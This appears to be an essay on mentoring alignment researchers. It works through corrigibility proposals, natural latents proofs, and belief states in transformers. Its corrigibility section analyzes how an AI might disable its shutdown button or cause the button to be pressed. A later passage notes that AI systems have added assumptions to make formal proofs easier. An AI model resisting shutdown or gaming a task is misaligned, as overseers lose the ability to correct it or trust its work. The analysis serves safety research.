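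For example, suppose an agent in a world with two rooms can either stay where it is or move to the other room. It has four policies: always end up in room A, always end up in room B, stay wherever it is, or keep switching. If each room's reward per minute is chosen at random, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. The first two policies are therefore each optimal half the time, and the other two almost never are. A rock can only stay wherever it is, which is almost never optimal, so it fails the test.

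But the rock fails only because we assumed it could move. If staying is its only possible action, it has only one policy, which is optimal for every reward. The definition doesn't specify which actions a system has available, so the mentee has to decide that first.

In a follow-up, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, the mentee tried the definition on clear cases. He trained classifiers to recognize coherence as he had defined it, then gave them new policies that intuitively seemed coherent or incoherent. The classifiers gave the expected answers. This is encouraging, but he chose the cases for testing his own definition, and a mentor could supply some harder ones.

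Another mentee published his existing beliefs in *Goal-directedness* before he started a project on the topic under Adam Shimi in 2022, so that he could compare them with what he believed later. With such a record, supervisor and mentee can both see whether an objection changed the idea or only its wording.

### Corrigibility as a list of requirements

If we can't keep an AI from having goals, we may want it to accept correction anyway. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small part of this problem, an AI with a shutdown button. They described corrigibility informally, as cooperating with people's attempts to correct the system, but they were not yet sure exactly what behavior this involves. For the shutdown button, they listed five minimum requirements for the AI's utility function:

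1. The AI should shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It should have no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It should have no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It should build other AI systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

A list like this is easier to criticize than a one-sentence definition, because a mentor can test a proposal against each item separately. A reward for shutting down meets the first requirement, but a reward that is too small gives the AI a reason to keep its programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is too large, the AI may do something alarming to get them to press it.

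Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. Let U_N be the AI's normal utility and U_S a utility function that rewards shutting down. After the AI takes an action a, its total utility is

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if someone does

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a], and E means the expected value. The term f(a) compensates the AI for being shut down, so that it expects the same utility either way.

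Suppose running normally is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and someone has a one-half chance of pressing the button. Disabling the button lowers the total by 1. Without compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average and disabling it is worth 9. With compensation, shutdown is worth 0 + 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 and the AI has no reason to disable it. Now suppose disabling the button adds 1 instead, perhaps because the code that monitors it takes up memory the AI could use.

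| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation, disabling costs 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Compensation, disabling costs 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Compensation, disabling gains 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the last case, the AI disables the button. It has no incentive to avoid shutdown, but it also has none to keep shutdown working. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the AI won't give up anything, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't spend a minute making the machines stop when someone presses the button. This violates the fourth requirement.

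The compensation can also give the AI a reason to cause the button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine that the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so running normally is worth 10, and the AI is compensated with the same amount after tails. It therefore expects 10 and builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

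A mentee might repair the first failure by adding 2 points for keeping the button. This works in the example, but the AI will still disable the button when doing so gains it 3 points. If the mentee tells the AI to preserve the button at all costs, it may spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that the button works. Soares and colleagues suspect that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict, and that nobody has yet said how much of its normal goal a corrigible AI should give up to stay correctable. The failed formula helped to clarify the requirements.

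### Incomplete preferences and ranked goals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving the AI incomplete preferences, so that it has preferences between futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but not between futures in which it shuts down at different times. This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a dollar more, but someone who can't compare a career in law with one in music won't choose one just because it pays a dollar more. An AI with incomplete preferences of this kind has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown.

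Critics worry that people could exploit such an AI by getting it to swap a long run for a short one, and then the short one for a slightly worse long run. Thornley replies that the AI can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

The button example is a harder test. Suppose disabling the button makes shutdown less likely but not impossible, and the AI compares long runs only with long runs and short runs only with short runs, ignoring how likely each is. If disabling the button lowers the AI's payoff by 1, it gets 9 instead of 10 in a long run, so it leaves the button alone. If disabling the button raises the payoff by 1, it gets 11, so it disables the button, just as the indifferent AI did. Thornley expects resisting shutdown to lower the payoff at least a little. That may usually be true, but it is an assumption about the world, and a mentee should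 write it down next to the proposal.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five separate scores: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the AI can act, wait for a human's permission, or switch itself off, it always waits.

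The definitions already contain part of this result, because the top-ranked score rewards the AI for waiting and penalizes the other two moves. But the proof also shows what the scheme needs, such as an upper limit on the task's value, without which no fixed set of weights would be enough.

The second score fails the check for triviality. Nayebi defines the "off" states as those that result when the AI switches itself off, or when it waits and the human answers "off". He then calls the switch functional if waiting and hearing "off" leads to one of these states, which by definition it always does. Even if someone had cut the wire and the AI kept running, the resulting state would count as "off". The second score is therefore always zero, so it can't reward the AI for protecting the switch. (If Nayebi means to assume that the switch always works, the AI has nothing to protect.) A mentee could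 repair this by defining an "off" state as one in which the AI takes no further actions, and then check whether the theorem still holds.

Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. His guarantee of a good outcome holds only if a vigilant human switches the AI off whenever acting looks worse than stopping.

### How Max Harms found a flaw in his own formula

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in *0. CAST* that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, since any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. He wanted an AI that treats itself as a flawed tool and helps people fix its flaws. He tried to express this in a formula that rewards the AI for giving a person power, where having power means that what happens depends on the person's choices.

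The formula compares two imagined situations. In the first, a person acts on randomly chosen values, whatever their real values are. In the second, they act on their real values. The AI's score is how good the first outcome is minus how good the second is, both judged by the randomly chosen values. Harms subtracted the second term so that a person with no influence would have zero power.

Suppose the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink 0, and a ruined world −100 (these figures are invented). A helpful AI serves whatever the person orders, so the first term is 1, the second averages one half, and the AI scores one half.

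Another AI serves the order only if the order differs from what the person really wants, and otherwise ruins the world. Half the time, the random values match the real ones, so both terms are −100 and cancel out. The other half, the first term is 1 and the second is −100, so the score is 101. This AI averages 50.5, far more than the helpful one. In real life, people usually order what they want, so this AI would usually ruin the world.

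About a year after publishing the proposal, Harms described this error and added warnings to the original. He considered dropping the subtracted term, but worried that an AI with ambiguous instructions would then gather power, because most values a person might have would favor that. He kept the formula only as a cautionary tale, but still thinks corrigibility is a promising target.

He also revised an argument based on the hope that an almost corrigible AI would help its developers correct its remaining flaws. Jeremy Gillen, another researcher, convinced him that "almost" is ambiguous here, because an AI can behave almost corrigibly and still be built so differently from a fully corrigible one that developers would have to start over. The two later recorded a debate, *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, about what they still disagreed on.

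Harms had made much the same mistake as many entrants in ARC's contest. He had good reasons to think a helpful AI would score well on his formula, but he hadn't worked out which AI would score highest. Several people had given him early feedback on the proposal, but he reports that none of the researchers who read it seemed to notice the problem. As far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had seriously checked the mathematics. He found the error while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request.

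## Proofs as feedback: the natural latents theorems

Several people read Harms's formula without noticing its flaw, apparently because they didn't work through the mathematics. Anyone who tries to prove a theorem has to do that work. If a step doesn't follow, the claim may be false, or it may need an unstated assumption, such as the limit on what one invitation can do in Wentworth's conjecture workshop. Working out a very simple case shows what the theorem means, and a finished proof shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions.

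Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell experienced all of this publicly while working on their theorems about natural latents, including publishing a proof that turned out to be wrong.

### When two minds share a concept

Two minds can make the same predictions and still think in different terms, as ARC's breaker kept pointing out about the AI guarding the diamond. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation between those terms is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, a quantity in their model that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Alice wants to be sure that, whichever latent Bob uses, anyone who knew its value could work out the value of hers.

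Her latent, Λ, has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once we know X.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. In practice they usually hold only approximately, so the theorems also allow for small errors.

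Suppose Λ is the toss of a fair coin, and X₁ and X₂ are two exact records of it. Both conditions hold. Now suppose each record is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. Once we know how the coin landed, seeing one record doesn't help us predict the other, so mediation still holds exactly. But someone who reads "heads" in one record is only 90 percent sure of it. Their uncertainty falls only from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so redundancy fails badly. Redundancy nearly holds if X₁ and X₂ are each a batch of nine such records, because the majority in a batch is wrong less than once in a thousand times, which leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls of a biased die in a similar way.

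When the conditions hold exactly, it is easy to prove that they are enough. Suppose Bob's latent did not determine whether Alice's was heads or tails. His latent must also satisfy mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix its value. X₁ would then sometimes indicate heads while X₂ indicated tails. But redundancy means the two always agree, so Bob's latent must determine the value of Alice's.

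A mentee can check whether Alice really needs redundancy by imagining that Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, so we must be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁. If Bob uses X₂ instead, we must be able to work it out from X₂. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition, so nothing weaker would give Alice her guarantee.

Wentworth and Lorell also check the approximate theorem on an example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. Using a short program, they calculate that the remaining uncertainty about the first answer, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits. They then estimate the same number by hand. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is uncertain only if the bias is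 that close to one half. This happens about 6 percent of the time, and her uncertainty is then about one bit, so the estimate is 0.06 bits. A mentor can teach the habit of checking a program's output against a hand estimate in an afternoon, and it catches many programming errors.

### A published proof with a false step

The redundancy condition rules out some latents that seem harmless. Suppose Λ consists of the coin toss and an unrelated die roll. Nobody can work out the die roll from X₁, so Λ isn't natural, although we can make it natural by dropping the die. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser condition, under which X₂ gives no further information about Λ once we know X₁, and vice versa. This Λ meets the looser condition. They call latents that meet the looser condition stochastic and those that meet the strict one deterministic. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in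 data, so it would be useful to know that whenever one exists, so does a deterministic latent that is nearly as good.

This is true if the conditions hold exactly. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that it is also true approximately, and in August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They had spent most of four months on it and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

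One step came from a companion post, Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). It replaces the value of a stochastic latent with a new value drawn using only the information X₂ gives about the latent. Once we know X₂, X₁ therefore adds no information about the new value. The post claimed that if the original latent's errors were at most ε, then once we know X₁, X₂ adds at most 9ε of information about the new value. This is plausible because X₁ and X₂ contained almost the same information about the original latent.

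They measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. It isn't a true distance, because the divergences along an indirect route can add up to less than the direct one. They therefore switched to a true distance whose square is nearly proportional to KL divergence when two distributions are very similar. They needed three steps of length at most √ε, and squaring the total of 3√ε gives 9ε. To cover larger errors, they mixed the latent with a constant, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. It then seemed enough to prove the result for tiny errors.

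The mistake was in combining these two moves. The measures match only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, so a small difference isn't enough. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 1 percent and the other gives 0.01 percent. Dividing both by a million makes the difference negligible, but the ratio is still 100. At that ratio, the approximation gives less than half the true divergence, however small the probabilities are.

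Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported this in October 2025. They had started a project with the research group Dovetail to get experience with proofs about natural latents, and had planned to try for the prize until the published proof ended the competition. They worked through that proof and looked for a better constant than nine. They felt confident of every step when a numerical search found a case that violated the bound. One of them was convinced it was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. When they recomputed the case with software that can calculate to any precision, the new error was still more than ten times the original. They went back to the proof and found the incorrect step.

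Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and had also blamed rounding. Both pairs doubted the evidence against the proof because they trusted the proof. A mentee who finds an apparent counterexample to a mentor's theorem will feel even more pressure to assume that his code is wrong, and checking the counterexample with greater numerical precision is an easy way to find out.

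Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the step might only need more careful accounting, then checked further and posted updates as they went. The two pairs found cases in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing nine with a larger constant could not save the claim. Wentworth and Lorell soon thought it more than 80 percent likely that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". The translation theorem about Alice and Bob still stands because it doesn't use this step.

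### The repair and its price

At the end of October, Lorell proved that resampling does work if we measure errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. Its square root is a true distance, so the step-by-step argument needs no approximation. Each error of the new latent is then at most five times the sum of the old errors, and the result covers mediation as well as redundancy.

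Lorell wasn't sure that this justified using the new measure everywhere. The two measures can disagree sharply about rare events. If a model assigns zero probability to an event that happens once in a thousand times, its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0005 bits. If the rare event is a catastrophe, KL divergence may be the measure we want. One reader commented that anyone who wishes KL divergence were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool, since it measures the loss from using a false distribution to model a true one. A mentor could ask of any similar repair what the new measure is for, besides making the proof work.

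Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove the larger theorem in its original form. Three simple deterministic latents are always available: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. They hoped to show that if all three are poor, every stochastic latent must be poor too. When they described this strategy in January 2026, a reader replied with a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are strings of bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are random. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but a constant misses it entirely, and a copy of either string includes a half that the other doesn't have. The counterexample rules out their strategy in general but doesn't affect the theorem itself.

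They made more progress on a special case in which X₁ and X₂ can each take only two equally likely values. For that case, they had an almost complete proof that the best deterministic latent has at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Long searches over somewhat larger cases found no higher ratio, so they still believed the theorem was true.

### Whether the theorems are about concepts

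Even the theorem that stands doesn't show that human concepts are natural latents. It assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. *Natural Abstractions are observer-dependent* is one critique of Wentworth's program, and *Abstractions are not Natural*, which came out of conversations in an agent foundations fellowship, covers much of the same ground. A critic who thinks abstractions depend on the observer can accept the proof and still reject this assumption.

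The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. Suppose "diamond" is a natural latent over two parts of ARC's vault, and the AI's latents explain how those parts are connected. The AI's latents must then determine whether the diamond is there, but the owner still doesn't know how to read the answer off the network. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

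In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had examined an earlier stage of the program. They separated its main claims, wrote formal proofs of several results that Wentworth had argued for less formally, and criticized its progress, relevance to alignment and methods. They also pointed out that some key claims had no theoretical support. Chan proved the Telephone theorem, which concerns what information survives passing down a long chain of variables. Lang proved a result about when a short summary can replace a large amount of data.

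Wentworth basically agreed with that last criticism. He had assumed that when two distant parts of the world constrain each other exactly, the constraint is usually simple, as it tends to be in physics. In hindsight, he thought this was arguably not true in general. For example, two identical copies of a long book constrain each other exactly, but the constraint is the whole text, which is hardly an abstraction. Chan and colleagues also doubted that the theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether different minds converge on the same concepts.

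An audit like this would suit many mentees. They don't yet need the taste to choose a good problem, because the senior researcher has already chosen it. When a proof fails, they learn something the researcher may not know. They also have to list the program's claims before proving any of them, and in doing so they notice which ones lack a proof.

Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* warns about the opposite mistake. The first trap is obsessive formalization, an "almost pathological need" to turn every muddy discussion into mathematics. Someone who does this may come to prefer an inaccurate formal version to the informal idea, and then forget the idea. Shimi also warns against applying mathematical standards to deconfusion, where they may not fit. He says he is prone to this way of thinking himself, and that it mostly affects people with a background in mathematics or theoretical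 computer science.

One reader replied that someone who has truly stopped being confused about a concept should be able to formalize it without much further effort. On this view, trouble formalizing it is a sign that the informal idea still contains an error. Shimi answered that it depends on the application. A researcher has to formalize a concept to put it into a program, but many other uses don't require that much precision.

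The resampling episode supports the reader's side. Two people who knew the subject well found the claim intuitive, and nobody could have shown that it was false for KL divergence while it stayed informal. The episode also shows how someone could fall into Shimi's first trap later. After months of work on constants and error measures, a mentee can easily forget to ask whether a smaller constant would help anyone understand concepts better.

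### Kosoy's fixed agenda

In his introduction to an interview with the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, Will Petillo wrote that philosophical questions about what it means to have goals are accessible to everyone but too imprecise for anyone to make progress on. Kosoy deals with this by choosing the mathematical setting first. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes her learning-theoretic agenda as an effort to formalize general intelligence and value alignment. The agenda uses computational learning theory, which studies what a learner can learn with limited data and computing time, and algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

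In *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, Kosoy said people might get a significantly larger share of her time if they worked on problems within her research agenda. She had a list of "shovel ready" problems, and most of the contact would be remote. This arrangement suits proofs well because mentor and mentee can check a proof by email and the mentee doesn't have to decide what to define. But the mentee therefore gets little practice in choosing definitions.

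It isn't clear how well this has worked. Kosoy wrote later that she didn't know whether she was a poor mentor, had chosen the wrong candidates, had no suitable candidates to choose from, or was just unlucky. At the time, she was working with a collaborator who had come to her another way.

Even a good proof can be a poor measure of an applicant. One person who looked at the application problems for an agent foundations stream at MATS thought he could solve two of them with tedious proofs that offered little general insight. He wanted to know what skill the problems were meant to test. A mentor could learn more by asking applicants which assumption they would try to drop next and what they expect to happen without it.

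### When AI systems write the proofs

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. He had spent about a month working out how to use language models to write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small trusted program checks every step. He declined to write the proof out in prose. It shows that the total error, measured by the original KL divergence, grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Lorell expected the true factor to be around 2, and within weeks other people using AI models had lowered the proven bound to 96.

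Lean checks that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. One reader had seen AI systems add assumptions that made their task easier. He had written his own formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's proof appeared, and he connected the two with a little extra code. This is stronger evidence that the statement means what was intended than a review by more AI models, which another reader had tried, because models may miss the same errors. Readers could also check the definitions at the top of the file without following the proof.

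AI systems also found counterexamples. One reader hoped for a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent would have to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Another reader's AI model refuted it with a fair coin, a noisy copy of the coin, and a stochastic latent that occasionally shows the coin's value and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates very slightly better than a constant and has almost no redundancy error. A deterministic latent that mediates as well can't be constant, so it has a fixed redundancy error however rarely the stochastic one shows the coin. No constant multiple of the stochastic latent's error can therefore bound it in every case. A mentee could have worked on the stronger version for weeks before noticing this.

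For mathematics in general, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. It followed a May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI came across that disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

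If a model can prove a mentee's lemma overnight, the proof no longer shows that the mentee understands the lemma. Gillen and Harwood worked through the broken proof for about 20 hours before they found the flaw, then spent several days understanding and verifying it. They might have learned less from a formal proof that compiled. A mentor can preserve some of this learning by having mentees work out a special case and predict whether the general claim is true before they ask a model to prove it.

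Models also make it easier to keep working on a problem after it has stopped mattering. One of the people who extended Lorell's result said he had used a great many tokens on it but not much of his own time. He didn't think it was particularly important for the natural abstractions agenda, but he had enjoyed the challenge.

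## Predictions about trained networks: belief states in transformers

A mentee can prove a theorem about natural latents without making any claim about a particular AI system. Some mentors therefore ask theorists what their theory implies about a network that someone could train this month, before anyone looks inside it. *Definitive confirmation of shard theory* was an April Fools' joke, but its advice seems sincere. It suggested that readers see how well they could predict alignment results today "before trying to predict what happens for 500IQ GPT-5".

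Few theories in alignment are precise enough to meet this demand. One exception is a theory from physics that, in 2024, correctly predicted an intricate pattern inside a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### What an observer should believe

Suppose a machine with two hidden states prints a 0 or a 1 every second. It prints 0 with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer knows all this but can't see the state, so she starts by giving each state probability 0.5.

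She then sees a 0. The probability that the machine was in the first state and printed a 0 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for the second state it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so she should believe with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 that the machine was in the first state. It may have switched since, so her belief that it will be in the first state at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next symbol is a 1, her belief that the machine was in the first state when it printed that symbol falls to about 0.42. If the 1 had come first and the 0 second, it would have been 0.58, so she needs to track the order of the symbols as well as how many of each she has seen.

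Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the rule for any number of states as

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η lists the observer's probabilities, one for each hidden state, and x is the symbol she sees. Each entry in the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of printing x and moving from one given state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, T⁽⁰⁾ has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), and the formula turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.74, 0.26) in one step.

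The theory behind this is computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study how well chaotic systems can be predicted. Paul Riechers, who co-wrote the paper, explained its main idea in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024). A predictor should treat two histories as the same if and only if they imply the same probabilities for the whole future. This holds even if the predictor is scored only on the next symbol, because a detail that doesn't affect that symbol may affect one ten symbols later, and the predictor can't recover the detail once it has discarded it.

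For recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next, this follows from a theorem published in 2001. Transformers have no such memory, so Shai and colleagues could only conjecture that the same information would be in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They also conjectured that a linear formula could recover the beliefs from those numbers.

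Adam Shai had spent a decade in neuroscience, where he never found a good use for computational mechanics. According to his April 2024 blog post of the same title, he began the project on a grant and continued it as an affiliate of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems). Riechers, a theoretical physicist who had already published on the mathematics, was a MATS scholar for part of the time. Neither was a beginner, so the case is better evidence of what experts can do by applying a mature theory to a network than of what a mentee could do in three months.

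### The three-state experiment

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then prints the letter matching its current state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

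An observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the observer starts in the center. After an A, the probabilities are 85 percent for state A and 7.5 percent for each of the others. If a B follows, they become about 36 percent for A, 59 percent for B and 5 percent for the third state. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted one nearer that letter's corner. After two letters there are nine such triangles, partly overlapping, and after three there are 27. The points an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and we can draw it without training a network.

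Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten letters. Its residual stream had 64 numbers. There are 59,049 strings of ten letters, few enough to run them all. For each input, they calculated the correct belief b with the formula and recorded the 64 numbers a in the final layer. They used ordinary linear regression to find the W and c for which Wa + c came closest to b on average. When they plotted the values of Wa + c, they saw the fractal.

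A regression that can freely combine 64 numbers might produce an impressive picture from almost anything, so the controls matter. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the target was still the same fractal, but the regression mapped every input to the center of the triangle. With the unshuffled beliefs, a regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. The pattern was missing early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved. At the end of training, the average squared error was about 0.0004, so the recovered probabilities were typically off by no more than about 0.02.

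### A rival explanation

The two-state machine suggests a more boring explanation. If the observer's belief in the first state is b, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 0.2 + 0.6b. Any network that predicts the next symbol correctly therefore contains b in a thin disguise, whether or not it keeps track of anything else. The same is true of Mess3, where the probability of an A is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in state A. The fractal might just be the network's next-letter predictions, drawn on a different scale. (Even that would not be automatic. A transformer's last layer has to supply logarithms of probabilities, and it could do so without storing the probabilities in a form that a linear formula can read.)

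To separate the two explanations, Shai and colleagues needed a process in which different beliefs lead to the same next prediction. They used one that repeatedly prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where she is in the cycle and has just seen the first bit gives even odds for the second, whatever the first bit was. But she has to remember the first bit to predict the third. An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, and many of them lead to the same next prediction.

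The network represented these beliefs distinctly. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. The R² was only 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. This comparison is much better evidence for the theory than the fractal, although it is less visually striking. Shai later wrote that he should have included it in the original post.

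A mentor could still question this result on two grounds. First, the regression failed on the final layer and on every other single layer, and succeeded only when the researchers gave it all the layers at once. They explain that the last layer can drop any distinction the next prediction doesn't need. That is reasonable, but a theory that allows the pattern to be anywhere in the network is harder to refute than one that places it in a particular layer. Second, combining the layers gives the regression at least 256 numbers, while this process can produce at most 512 different strings of ten bits. Chance is unlikely to explain so close a match, but shuffling the beliefs here too would be an easy way to check.

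The theory doesn't imply that a good predictor must store its beliefs in a linearly readable form. Shai and colleagues cite a participant in a 2024 hackathon who chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the three-bit task perfectly, even though its beliefs are not linearly readable. If the regression had failed, the researchers could therefore have blamed the linear formula and kept the theory. A mentee who derives a prediction should mark which parts follow from the theory and which he added to make it testable.

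### What happened afterward

Another participant in the same hackathon found the predicted geometry in recurrent networks less than two months after Shai's post. The closest thing to a failed prediction came from transformers, where the workshop paper *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* reported fractals in the middle layers that resemble those of an ideal predictor but don't match them. An ideal predictor updates its belief one symbol at a time, while a transformer's attention mechanism has to combine information from all the earlier positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) changed the equations to allow for this and could then predict the intermediate patterns in detail, including how much attention the network gives each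 position.

Amending a theory this way is the right response to a mismatch, provided the amended version makes new predictions. This one did, because it also predicted the attention patterns, which the amendment was not needed to explain.

Scale is a bigger limit. The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues point out that for natural language, or even a board game, a full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network would have to compress them, and the theory did not yet cover how. They had also shown only that the beliefs are present, without finding the mechanism that updates them.

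Shai and Riechers founded an organization, Simplex, to continue the work. In a review written about 600 days after his post, Shai said that Simplex had grown to around ten people, was extending the theory to processes made of several parts, and had a team trying to break the theory and its experiments. He called the program "a bet" because it could fail to be useful at scale. By 2026, researchers were looking for belief geometry in pretrained language models, where nobody knows the true hidden process. Much of the difficulty is telling real belief states from clusters that only look like them.

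The two founders now mentor at MATS. On their stream's page, they offer projects that build on the belief-state result and seek fairly autonomous people who will lead a project of their own choice. This is more freedom than Wentworth thought wise after his first apprentice, but these mentees start with a theory they can use to find out when they are wrong.

### The maze predictions of 2023

Alex Turner's MATS team had a much looser theory, so it tried to learn from predictions in a different way. Its theory, shard theory, treats a network trained by reinforcement learning as a collection of influences on its decisions, called shards, that become active in different situations. The team took a network that others had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. The team wanted to know where the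 mouse would go when the cheese was somewhere else.

Throughout the project, team members separately wrote down what they expected, to guard against hindsight bias. Before publishing any results, Turner asked readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (TurnTrout, 2023), and promised to publish the results however they turned out. Readers' probabilities that the network plans toward a single objective ranged from 0.5 to 80 percent.

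Good questions were hard to write. Some asked for the probability that "we will conclude" something, and one reader answered, "conclude what you want%". His objection was fair, because such a question is partly about the researchers. Another reader suggested making separate predictions for whether a given assumption holds or not, because this makes a failure harder to explain away.

Turner's team published *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* in March 2023. Based on shard theory, the team had expected that the mouse would be more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. An agent that just wants its reward soon should care only about the length of the path. The first analysis supported the prediction. Using four measures of distance, the researchers correctly predicted in 83.3 percent of mazes whether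 the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 69.1 percent if they had always guessed that it would.

One of the other three measures had the opposite effect to what the team expected. When the team checked its statistics more carefully, this effect appeared to be an artifact, but the evidence for the straight-line effect also became weak. The two distances from mouse to cheese are highly correlated, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not make the predictions worse. The researchers still thought the straight-line effect was probably real. A mentee who had stopped after the first analysis would have counted the result as a clear success for the theory.

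One group of activations halfway through the network seemed to mark where the cheese was. On a hunch, Turner set a single activation in that group to a large value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. This was the most striking result, but he had been too excited to write down a prediction first. Readers had given probabilities of 1 to 40 percent that editing at most one activation in 10,000 could send the mouse to a range of places in three-quarters of mazes. Nobody could score their answers when the result came out, because the team hadn't yet measured how often the edit worked.

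Writing predictions down didn't prevent bias either. The team had expected one goal involving cheese and another involving the top-right corner, and for a while it dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. Turner kept a useful record of how his views changed. He first gave a 60 percent probability that a similar trick would quickly alter a language model's values, lowered it to 35 when some attempts on the maze network failed, and raised it to 65 a few days later after further results. He also promised a post comparing the team's predictions with what happened, but the four posts collected in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) don't include one.

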